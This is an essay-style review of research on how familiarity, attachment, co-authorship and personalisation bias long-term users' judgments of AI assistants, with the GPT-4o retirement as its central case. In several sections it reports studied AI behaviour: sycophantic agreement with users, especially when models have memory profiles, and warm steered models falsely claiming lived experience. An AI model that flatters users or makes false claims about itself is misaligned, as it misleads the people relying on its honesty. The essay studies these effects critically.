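Agreement on conscientiousness and emotional stability rose significantly in the first eight weeks. After that, it did not rise for any trait, and it fell for creativity. The students still felt they knew one another better each time, with averages of 3.83, 4.87 and 5.07 on a seven-point scale. Sullivan and Chapdelaine explain this by saying that anyone can see at once whether a person is outgoing, but people find out whether someone is reliable only when they have to rely on them. This explanation fits AI systems well, since a user learns whether an assistant admits mistakes only after it has made some.

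The trustworthiness ratings matter most here because the scale covered honesty. In the first week, raters' agreement about trustworthiness was not distinguishable from zero. After 22 weeks, most of which the participants spent living together, less than a quarter of the variation in these ratings came from the person being rated, while 31% was specific to the pair of rater and person rated. Careful long-term users of one AI system may likewise disagree about its honesty.

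Park, Kraus and Ryan (1997), in *Longitudinal Changes in Consensus as a Function of Acquaintance*, had students rate their dormmates four times over a year. Agreement on the main personality traits did not increase, although the students felt they knew each other better. The first ratings came after about two weeks, so the study may have missed an early rise in agreement. Groups who agreed about whom they liked were also more likely to agree about traits. Forum users who all like the same assistant could therefore agree about its character for reasons that have little to do with its behaviour.

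But agreement can stay level while accuracy improves. Kenny (2021), a psychologist who helped develop the social relations model of ratings, puts agreement between judges at about 0.20 when they have just met someone and about 0.40 after long acquaintance, with most of the rise very early. In Kenny's model, the first 0.20 comes entirely from shared stereotypes and the later 0.40 entirely from the person's real personality. Two long-term users who call Claude cautious are more likely to have seen it being cautious than two newcomers, who may have read the same articles.

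Kenny's (2021) companion review of whether people see others as they see themselves also reports that agreement rises with familiarity, though the gains are small. In one study it cites, agreement rose by about 0.02 a year. In another, the correlation was 0.46 for people who knew each other well and 0.38 for strangers and casual acquaintances. Long-term users may also pay closer attention than these averages suggest. In an experiment Kenny describes, when participants expected to depend on one of the people they were judging for help with a later task, the share of variation that came from the person being judged was over 25% higher than when they had no such expectation. A programmer whose deadline depends on Claude has a similar reason to watch it carefully.

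### Liking that comes from repetition

Users can come to like a system more over time even if they learn nothing good about it. The best-known familiarity effect is the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like something more simply because one has encountered it repeatedly. *Attitudinal effects of mere exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) begins with a news story about a student who attended a class in Oregon inside a large black bag, with only his feet showing. According to the professor, the other students' hostility turned to curiosity and finally to friendship.

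In one experiment, Zajonc had 72 people practise pronouncing invented "Turkish" words. Each person saw some of the twelve words once, others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, and two not at all. They then guessed how good or bad each word's meaning was. Zajonc varied how often each word appeared from person to person, and all twelve got better ratings from the people who had seen them more often. Practice had also made the frequent words easier to pronounce, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, for about two seconds at a time. The effect appeared again for all but one character.

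The ratings rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 to 10 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. For someone who has five sessions every working day, the first two days would add about as much as the next four weeks or so. A system used for a year (about 1,300 sessions) would also have a lasting advantage over one used for a week (25 sessions). But Zajonc used at most 25 exposures, so this extrapolates from one week of use to a year.

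Later work gives reasons for caution in applying the mere exposure effect to long-term users. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.26, which psychologists regard as moderate and which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in ratings. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* describes a 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues of 268 curves from 81 articles. On average, liking rose, peaked and then fell. The turning point varies with the material and the way people encounter it. Ratings of some paintings began to fall after more than one showing, and after 30 plays of a song in a row, more listeners liked it less than liked it more. No single turning point can therefore be applied to chatbots, and a year of daily use could be well past the peak.

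The evidence on exposure to people is mixed. Simply Psychology also describes a 1992 experiment in which four similar-looking women attended 0, 5, 10 or 15 sessions of a university course without speaking to any students. The students later rated the women's photographs, and the more often a woman had attended, the more attractive they found her. But *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) reports four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, with 100 people in each, that found no effect of repetition on liking for faces. The team did detect a preference for younger faces, so the method could pick up differences in liking. They suggest that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on a face alone.

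A user's fondness for an assistant after a year may be partly an effect of familiarity and partly a fair response to good service, since the assistant also answers questions and sometimes saves hours of work. Zajonc described the same problem with people. Social interaction was known to make people like each other more, but nobody could say how much of that came from exposure alone.

### The halo effect

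Liking a system can affect how a user judges its specific qualities through the halo effect, the tendency for one good quality to influence judgments of unrelated ones. A user who enjoys an assistant's prose might also rate the assistant as careful and honest without evidence of either.

The halo may be weaker for moral traits than for ability. *Reevaluating the beautiful is moral stereotype* (Bocian, Szekely-Copîndean and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies of physical attractiveness. Good looks strongly raised ratings of social competence and intelligence, but had a weak effect on ratings of integrity and none on ratings of concern for others. If good prose has a similar effect, it should do more to make an assistant seem clever than honest.

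Liking is more of a problem than looks when people judge character. Bocian and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which shared beliefs, facial mimicry or mere exposure made people like someone more and then judge that person's moral character more favourably. Repeated exposure can therefore affect judgments of honesty by increasing liking. In other experiments they cite, liking influenced judgments of moral character more than information about the person's behaviour did, and it still had an influence when the researchers asked people to set it aside. Participants mostly judged people they hardly knew, whereas a user with a year of sessions has much more behaviour to go on. Some of the evidence is also statistically fragile. In the first of the 2025 experiments, in which 788 Americans looked at photographs, the evidence that liking links looks to perceived morality was no longer significant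 once the researchers removed outliers.

Silver and colleagues had 142 people who already knew each other solve puzzles together in an online escape-room game, in 30 groups of three to five. Everyone rated their companions a week before the game and again just after it. Those who had liked a companion more beforehand raised their ratings of that person's sociability (which included kindness, empathy and humility) more. Ratings of competence depended on how well the companion had actually done, while ratings of sociability depended on how well the rater thought the companion had done. The study was not preregistered, but the difference is plausible for AI as well. Whether an assistant's code runs puts some limit on how capable a fond user can think the assistant is, but there is no equally firm check on how kind they think it is.

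### Five days with a chatbot

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), which reports a Google DeepMind trial. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions. One kept no memory between sessions, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third received a profile drawn from a survey the participant had filled in beforehand. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

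Participants rated the chatbot and the conversation after every session. The table shows the average change per session and an effect size, d, which is that change divided by the scatter the statistical model doesn't explain.

| Rating | Change per session | d per session | Implied change from session 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | 0.19 | +0.60 |
| Competence | +0.14 | 0.15 | +0.56 |
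| Usefulness | +0.14 | 0.12 | +0.56 |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | +0.11 | 0.12 | +0.44 |
| Appropriateness of its answers | −0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Closeness, competence and usefulness rose in all three groups, and adapting the chatbot's answers to what it knew about the user made no significant difference to any of them. Participants did notice the personalisation, since they rated both personalised versions as much more tailored to them than the version without a memory. Averaged over the five days, closeness was 4.16 for the chatbot with no memory, 4.18 for the one with a memory and 4.22 for the one with the survey profile. Given the margin of error, the true difference between the survey version and the one without a memory could be up to about a third of a point. Five short conversations also give a system much less to remember than a year of daily work does.

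The group without personalisation is the most informative here, because its chatbot began each day knowing nothing about the user and so can't have earned higher ratings by getting to know them. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to repeated exposure, which could still have made the ratings more accurate rather than more biased. A cautious person might give a new chatbot a middling score for competence and raise it after five good conversations, and people also get better at asking for what they want. Ratings for appropriateness stayed flat, which is evidence against a halo effect that raises every rating. The topic also changed every day, so if everyone got the topics in the same order, ratings may have risen because the later topics suited the chatbot better.

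### From people to AI systems

The study lasted five days, so it can't show how closeness changes over a year. If closeness kept rising by 0.15 points per session, six months at five sessions a day would add almost 100 points, more than the rating scale allows. The rise has to slow down, and it may reverse. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to compare the chatbot with another one. A person can feel closer to an assistant every day and still think a rival is more honest, and they might warm to the rival just as quickly.

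A trial could settle this by randomly assigning people to use system A or system B for several months, then having everyone try both and compare them. If each group preferred its own system by one point, familiarity would have shifted preferences by one point toward the system people had used, and neither system would be better on average. Some of that point would come from real skill at using the system, and some of the rest might come from attachment.

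Judgments of character are harder to check for accuracy when the subject is an AI than when it is a person. Researchers who study personality judgments often use the person's self-ratings as the standard, and EJP Blog's *Are more physically attractive people's personalities judged more accurately?* describes averaging these with ratings from people close to that person. AI has no agreed equivalent. A model's description of itself comes from the same training as the behaviour it describes, and it may change with the system prompt. Other long-term users' reports would be the nearest equivalent to close friends' ratings, but those reports are what needs checking. Counts of behaviour, such as how often a system abandons a correct answer when the user objects, are a better standard, but they cover only the situations someone thought to count, and someone still has to decide which behaviours amount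 to honesty.

Knowledge of an AI system also goes out of date faster than knowledge of a friend. According to Kenny, people's judgments of others' main traits have a stability of nearly 0.75 over many months. Claude Code changes so often that what a user learned about it in January could be wrong by September. If users' fondness for it lasted longer than their knowledge stayed accurate, long experience would bias their judgment and do little to improve it.

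Liking an AI may also mislead a user more than liking a person would, because a developer can train a system to be likeable. If a user liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o because it agreed with them, and this affected their judgment of its honesty, they would have rated it as more honest because of behaviour that made it less honest.

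## How attachment and its loss affect comparisons

Attachment is an emotional bond that makes a user want to keep a particular system and feel its removal as a loss. It differs from liking, because someone can like an assistant and still be glad when a better one replaces it. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, describe the bond as one-way, like a viewer's bond with a television character, except that the user actually interacts with the AI.

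Psychologists often define attachment more strictly. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, lists four functions of an attachment bond in the classic theory. The person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. Dolan was reporting on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review found meaningful bonds but did not show attachment in this full sense. The looser definition is enough here because wanting to keep a system and feeling its loss are the parts most likely to affect a comparison.

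Attachment differs from satisfaction, familiarity and dependence on a tool in how a user reacts when a company replaces an assistant overnight with an equally capable one. A user who was merely satisfied carries on. One who was used to the old assistant finds the new one odd for a few weeks. One who depended on it for work loses time rebuilding prompts and routines, then recovers. An attached user may still miss the old assistant after adjusting to the new one, since, as Lakhan (2026) argues in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an equally capable replacement may not resolve the sense of loss. Real users can have several of these reactions at once, which makes the best-known case hard to interpret.

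### The end of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. VentureBeat reports that within hours people on forums were calling the new model cold, less creative and "robotic". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers on 9 August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on in their workflows (Lin, 2025, *Your 5 is Not My 4o*).

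On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after restoring it. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. These reasons include both practical dependence on the model and a preference for how it behaved.

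Users protested again. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day. This is a poor measure of how many people would have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Some of the remaining users tried to rebuild it through the API, which lets programmers use OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February (*Model Release Notes*), but gave business and education customers until 3 April to stop using it in custom versions of ChatGPT (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

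The protesters mostly agreed that GPT-4o was better. They could have meant that they preferred how it behaved, or that they missed a companion.

### What the protesters wrote

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected every public English-language post on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all of them, drew up ten codes for what people said about their relationship with the AI, and independently marked which codes applied to each post.

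About 13% of the posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on GPT-4o as a tool. About 27% expressed relational attachment, and 6.3% expressed both. One person wrote that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to their creative business. Another had named their assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

The 13% probably overstates how many posts were about work. Only two of the ten codes, for productivity and for over-reliance in decisions, plainly describe practical use, and together they cover at most 56 posts, or under 4%. Most of the rest seems to come from a code called "personal relevance", which is largely about feeling respected, validated and understood. The two trained readers often disagreed about where that code applied (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so even they had trouble distinguishing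 between using a tool and valuing a companion.

Many posts complained that OpenAI had taken away a choice. Lai's validation figures imply that the human readers found an explicit complaint of this kind in about 340 posts, or 23%. Lai searched the posts for set phrases to test whether complaints about lost choice went with a particular kind of protest. Among posts with phrases such as "no option" or "forced", 30.6% also used the language of rights and consent, compared with 14.9% of the others. Language of grief and friendship was about equally common in both groups, at 15.3% and 13.6%. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, 51.6% used rights language.

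Lai concludes that lost choice turned private grievances into a collective protest over rights. The association between coercive wording and rights language is suggestive, but the phrase lists may have produced some of it. "Removed without consent" is an example of coercive wording and "consent" is an example of rights language, so one phrase could count as both. The search also caught only about one in eight of the posts that readers had labeled as explicitly complaining about choice. Still, the readers' labels show that the complaint was common. This matters for comparisons because someone angry at being forced to switch may rate the new system lower whatever it does, even if they had no attachment to the old one.

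Posts under a protest hashtag record what protesters said but don't measure how common their feelings were, because people who preferred GPT-5, or never noticed the change, had no reason to write #keep4o. The percentages are shares of posts, not people. The ten most active accounts wrote 416 posts, which is 28% of the total and more than the 402 posts that expressed relational attachment. People campaigning in public also have a reason to exaggerate, and Lai didn't check whether their claims about GPT-5's answers were true.

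### Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5

If users were drawn to GPT-4o by its behaviour, people with no attachment to it should also have preferred it when they couldn't see its name. Two blind comparisons from August 2025 gave conflicting evidence on this.

Surge AI hired 490 evaluators, who held 850 conversations with the two models. Each evaluator wrote a prompt on a personal topic, such as sensitive life advice or venting, and saw replies labelled only A and B. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. They found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent and less robotic, but marked it down for sycophancy in 9% of conversations, compared with 2% for GPT-5.

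Surge calls this a clear preference in its conclusion, which is too strong. GPT-4o won about 408 conversations and GPT-5 about 366, excluding ties. If evaluators had no preference overall, a gap at least that large would still occur about 13% of the time. Surge sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that human judges notice things that benchmarks miss. It paid for the test itself and had no obvious reason to favour either model.

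The other comparison comes from a public website that an anonymous developer built. Visitors chose between pairs of answers to preset prompts, which ranged from creative writing to technical problems. At the end, they learned which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of the results people posted on social media favoured GPT-5.

Nobody outside the site knows what the visitors who didn't post their results chose. Suppose all visitors were evenly split, but 10% of those who favoured GPT-5 posted their result and only 8% of those who favoured GPT-4o did, perhaps because some in the GPT-5 group were surprised by their choice after a week of calling GPT-5 unbearable. Then 56% of the posted results would favour GPT-5. Surprise could equally have made those who favoured GPT-4o more likely to post, in which case the true majority for GPT-5 was larger than the posted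 results showed.

Chance and selective posting could explain the whole disagreement, but the tests also differed in ways that should produce one, so both results could be accurate for the prompts used. Surge chose topics on which warmth matters and didn't alter either model's style. The website also covered technical questions, and its creator told both models to answer briefly and without formatting so that voters couldn't recognise them, which removed much of the expansive style that GPT-4o's admirers liked. According to VentureBeat, technical users tended to report preferring GPT-5, while people who used AI for emotional support or creative work often still preferred GPT-4o.

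Together, the two blind tests suggest that people who couldn't see the models' names were split fairly evenly. Nearly half of Surge's evaluators preferred GPT-4o after a fresh conversation, so a bond isn't needed to explain that preference. These results don't explain why, as Lin reports, one user cried for a whole day. Such a strong reaction could come from attachment, or from GPT-4o suiting some people unusually well. Neither test can separate these explanations, because neither recruited people who had lost a system they used every day.

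### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

A randomised trial avoids the problem that users choose their own systems. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that deliberately created attachment by varying an AI's relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponds to this behaviour. They applied this "steering vector" in five doses, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (very warm).

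The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. Each participant talked to a single version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics, and to a version with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

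| Rating | Warm minus cold, in points | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with warm versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship later | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for starting levels |
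| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | Asked only at the end |
| AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 | Asked only at the end |

Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting to continue it. The two usually go together, but in this study people found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks passed while growing sadder about the conversations ending. About 23% of participants came to want their AI more while liking it less. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend time saying goodbye to their AI, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate trial in which 1,506 people had only one session.

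The study measured wanting with a single question about sadness, and most of the rise came in the last week, when the paid study was also ending. The study's end could have inflated the trend in every group, but it can't explain why people with the warm versions were sadder on average, because the study ended for everyone.

Attachment and appeal both peaked at a warmth of about +0.5, and the full dose put people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 sits at about +0.3, so ordinary assistants are fairly close to the dose with the largest effects. In the past year, 33% of their participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support, mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Attachment may therefore influence users' reports about everyday assistants, not only their reports about apps sold as companions.

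If people can want a system more while liking it less, someone who wants a system back doesn't necessarily think it was better. A developer or journalist who needs to know which system is better should ask that separately. However, attachment may do little harm to narrow judgments of usefulness. In the trial, warm versions made people sadder to leave but didn't make them rate the AI as more helpful. This evidence is only indirect, since nobody had to choose between their own AI and a rival.

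Users' judgments about what a system is seem less reliable. A month with a warm version made people more inclined to believe that AI systems in general have feelings, whereas a single session had no clear effect when measured a month later. A user who says that an assistant truly cares may therefore be describing the effect of a month of warm phrasing. Warmer steering also made the model more sycophantic in the researchers' tests, with sycophancy scores rising from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, just outside the range that participants used. Attached users may therefore be especially likely to be judging a system that agrees too readily.

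### Grief after an update

Everyone knew in advance when the trial would end, but companies can change a system without asking its users. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Companions that had flirted the day before now changed the subject. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, and that after the update they reacted much as people do to losing a partner. The survey on closeness had only 101 participants, recruited from Reddit groups for Replika users, so it is weak evidence about typical customers.

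The later version of this work, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, also covered the arrival of GPT-5. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the team classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing loss became more common for both. Among posts about losing a bond, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, using words like "depressed" or "can't cope".

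Not all of the new negativity was grief. Replika's users had lost a feature that some were paying for, and ChatGPT's users had lost their choice of models, so even satisfied customers with no attachment had reasons to complain. Posts saying that a chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else" are better evidence of attachment. De Freitas and colleagues think this sense of a broken identity causes the mourning.

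A belief like that changes what the user is comparing. Someone who thinks a companion has vanished asks whether the new system is still the same one, rather than which system gives better answers, and better answers can't make it the same. De Freitas and colleagues expected that even an added feature could cause mourning if it damaged the relationship. A user in that position could sincerely rate an improved system below the old one without finding any of its answers worse.

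### Why not simply ignore attached users?

Users may have become attached to a system because it was good. Lin objects to Altman and many of GPT-5's supporters attributing complaints about the model to emotion. Altman spoke of users who wanted a "yes man", and some people on Reddit described the critics as lonely or as not doing real work. Many of those critics had posted side-by-side screenshots of answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and Lin thinks GPT-4o's answers were better.

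The screenshots are weaker evidence than Lin suggests, because they are open comparisons and someone who tries ten prompts can post only the two that GPT-4o won. But they are still evidence about the answers, which anyone can read and judge regardless of the poster's feelings. The stereotype of the lonely user is also doubtful. Lakhan describes a new scale of attachment to AI, developed with 1,259 people, in which loneliness was associated with using AI in place of human contact but not with overall attachment.

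The critics were also right that GPT-5 was colder. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had deliberately made it less effusive and cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%. Surge, whose evaluators didn't know which model was which, described GPT-4o as a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as a "polite professional". Dismissing the attached users' reports would therefore have meant losing an accurate description of the update, though those users deserve less deference on whether it made ChatGPT worse.

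The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best support for the objection. Participants didn't choose their version, so the differences in attachment between versions must have come from how the AI behaved. Correcting for attachment statistically would therefore be a mistake. Suppose system A is warmer than system B, and people value the warmth and become attached because of it. An analyst who adjusts their ratings for attachment will remove part of the effect of the warmth and underestimate the difference between A and B.

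Even when attachment responds to something real about a system, it can be poor evidence that the system is honest or useful. People grew more attached to the warm versions partly because those versions claimed to have lived experience, which is false for a language model. They did not find the warm versions more helpful.

### What would tell the two apart

Researchers would need to vary a system's behaviour and its apparent identity independently to separate a preference for its behaviour from a reaction to losing a companion. Lakhan sketches such an experiment. It would compare a familiar persona with an unfamiliar assistant that has the same ability, speed and access to memory, and would separately vary whether users believe they are talking to the same companion.

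For GPT-4o, this could mean giving attached users either model, labeled with either name. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Told it is GPT-4o | Told it is GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Really GPT-4o | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Really GPT-5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

An open comparison would show only the 8.0 and the 5.5, a gap of 2.5 points. In the full table, 1.0 point of that gap comes from behaviour (8.0 − 7.0) and 1.5 points come from the name (8.0 − 6.5). The name would make no difference if the users had simply preferred how GPT-4o behaved, and it would account for nearly all of the gap if they had only missed a companion.

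The name could matter for other reasons, such as GPT-5's bad press or familiarity with GPT-4o. Two comparison groups would help, one of newcomers and one of people who had used GPT-4o just as long without becoming attached. If the name added 0.3 points for newcomers and 0.6 for unattached long-term users, attachment could account for about 0.9 of the 1.5 points. Researchers would also have to measure attachment before the old model disappears, because people grieving its loss may remember a closer bond than they had.

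Such a test would be hard to run well. Attached users might recognise GPT-4o from its emojis within a few lines, so the researchers should ask them to guess which model they had and check whether the name still influenced those who guessed wrong. The test would also involve telling some grieving people, falsely, that their companion was back. Warning participants that some names will be false would be more honest but would weaken the effect the researchers want to measure.

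Both models would also need the same access to each user's saved memories and instructions. Lin reports that many users had named their GPT-4o and built up months of shared history with it, so that even a fresh copy was no substitute. If attached users rejected a fresh copy as firmly as they rejected GPT-5, they could not be missing the model's general behaviour.

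## Judging a system the user has helped to shape

Many of the people who mourned GPT-4o had spent months naming it, instructing it and filling its memory, so part of what they lost was their own work. Long-term users who evaluate a system can hardly avoid judging some of their own work, as an auditor would if allowed to review accounts they had helped to prepare.

Users co-author with a system in three ways. They make things with it, such as novels and programs. They shape the system itself through instructions, stored memories and long conversations. Some also have it help write the assessment of itself.

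### Work made together

People tend to overvalue what they have made. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, asked 52 students to bid their own money for a plain black storage box. Some had just assembled the box from a kit, while the others had only inspected a finished one. The builders bid $0.78 on average, 63% more than the $0.48 the others bid for an identical box. Nobody could customise the box, so the builders weren't paying for a better match to their tastes.

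A second experiment compared the makers' judgment with other people's. Students who folded an origami frog or crane bid $0.23 for it, while students who didn't know who had made it bid $0.05. Bids for origami folded by experts were $0.27, so the makers valued their own work nearly as highly as other people valued the experts' work. Makers also seem to have expected others to agree with them. Another 14 students bid $0.19 for their own cranes and guessed that the average student would bid $0.21. A user who believes that anyone would admire the novel they wrote with Claude may be making the same mistake.

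The effect depended on finishing the job. In an experiment with Lego, students who built a set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's set. Students who built a set and then took it apart showed no significant preference for their own. A user who finished one project with Claude but dropped another with ChatGPT because a client cancelled it could therefore overrate what Claude helped to make.

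However, the IKEA effect experiments measured how people value a product, and nobody asked the builders to rate their tools. A programmer who is proud of an app might give Claude the credit or keep it all. Using AI also reduces the user's labour, which is supposed to cause the effect. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people who wrote less of a text felt less ownership of it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an older study of postcards, in which people whose AI wrote the whole message felt little ownership, yet did not name the AI as the author. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) reports that using AI in creative work reduces authenticity and love. The IKEA effect is probably stronger for a novelist who rewrites every paragraph than for someone who accepts whole drafts.

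People may even prefer the AI's work to their own. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own words.

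This preference is the opposite of what we would expect if people valued work more for having made it themselves. It is reasonable, since readers who didn't know which version was which found the AI's paragraphs clearer and much more informative. But it suggests that people readily adopt an AI's wording as their own view.

Writing with an AI can also change the user's own opinions. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a 2023 experiment with more than 1,500 people, some of whom wrote with an assistant that was biased on whether social media is good for society. They were twice as likely to take its side as people who wrote without AI. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a March 2026 study in which over 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty, some with biased autocomplete. This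 group's opinions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

If something similar happens over a year of daily writing, a user could come to share an assistant's outlook and then praise the assistant for being balanced. A rival assistant with a different slant would seem biased. But the experiments covered single essays, and the effect may not accumulate.

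### One model, different systems

With personalisation, a system adapts its answers to the information it has about each user, so two people using the same model may be judging different systems. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) tested this in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* with 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users. The participants pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the answers. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, where the model has no information about the user.

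Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, for example of restaurants or films. When asked about companies, the models included Tesla in 93% of answers through the API but only 35% of answers in users' accounts. At those rates, two API answers would disagree about including Tesla 13% of the time, and answers from two users' accounts would disagree 46% of the time. The other four prompts came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics. On one medical question, the accounts between them gave all four possible answers. That probably exaggerates how often accounts disagree about facts, because the researchers had picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently.

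Personalisation may not explain the whole gap, since a chat app differs from the API in other ways, such as its system prompt. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, switched off memory and chat history in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was still 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The companies don't disclose which exact version answers in the app, so some of the difference could come from slightly different models. Either way, even an account without memories or personal instructions doesn't show the user the bare model.

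### Does a system that knows its user agree more?

Models usually agree with a user more when they have context from that user's past conversations, though not every model does so, nor on every kind of question. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who made 90 queries each on average. Five models gave advice on personal dilemmas with and without this material, and the study measured how often they failed to find any fault with the person asking. A memory profile of the student increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

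What a system stores can greatly affect how often it adopts a user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user voiced a mistaken belief. They then asked a related question and counted how often a model adopted the user's mistake in place of an answer it would otherwise have got right. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation, but 41.2% of the time when it saw only the notes extracted by Mem0, a memory product. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

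The notes tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. In a further test on moral questions, Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken belief (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user then admitted the mistake. A user who argues with an assistant and never concedes may therefore find that it agrees with them more later. The tests used artificial conversations and separate memory products, so the rates may not hold for the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude.

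*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a smaller effect, but one that appeared in all 14 models. Placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The effect was weaker when a long conversation came between the profile and the question, though length may matter less than content. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes 80,433 trials in which the length of the earlier conversation mattered less than whether it contained agreement or correction.

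However, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalised models offered more emotional validation but mostly did not agree more with users' factual mistakes. Eight of nine models showed no significant change on philosophy questions, and seven of nine showed none on law. This conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to, because their largest increases in agreement came on moral questions and personal advice. Personalisation may also change the tone of an answer without changing its facts. In *OP-Bench* (2026), switching memory on made the wording of answers more deferential for every type of user tested.

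The user's influence on a familiar system complicates any comparison with a new one. Someone who has used Claude for a year and tries ChatGPT for an afternoon is comparing an account full of memories with an empty one. The new account could seem colder and more critical even if both ran the same model.

### Do people prefer a model fitted to them?

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Meta's open model Llama by having 530 people from 52 countries talk to them without knowing which was which. These participants were among 1,500 people who, two years earlier, had described how they wanted an AI to behave and rated answers from various models.

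| Version | Preferred on the opening answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained further on everyone's ratings, with an adjustment for this person | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Trained further on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
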